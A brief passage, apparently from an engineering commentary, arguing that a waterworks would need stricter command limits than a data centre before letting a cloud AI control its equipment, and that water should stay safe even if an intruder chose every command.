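The design is a useful model for command limits and fallback control, but a waterworks would need stricter limits than a data centre because a wrong chlorine dose can make people ill, which is worse than overheating servers. Before connecting its equipment to an AI in the cloud, a waterworks should show that the water would stay safe even if an intruder chose every command.
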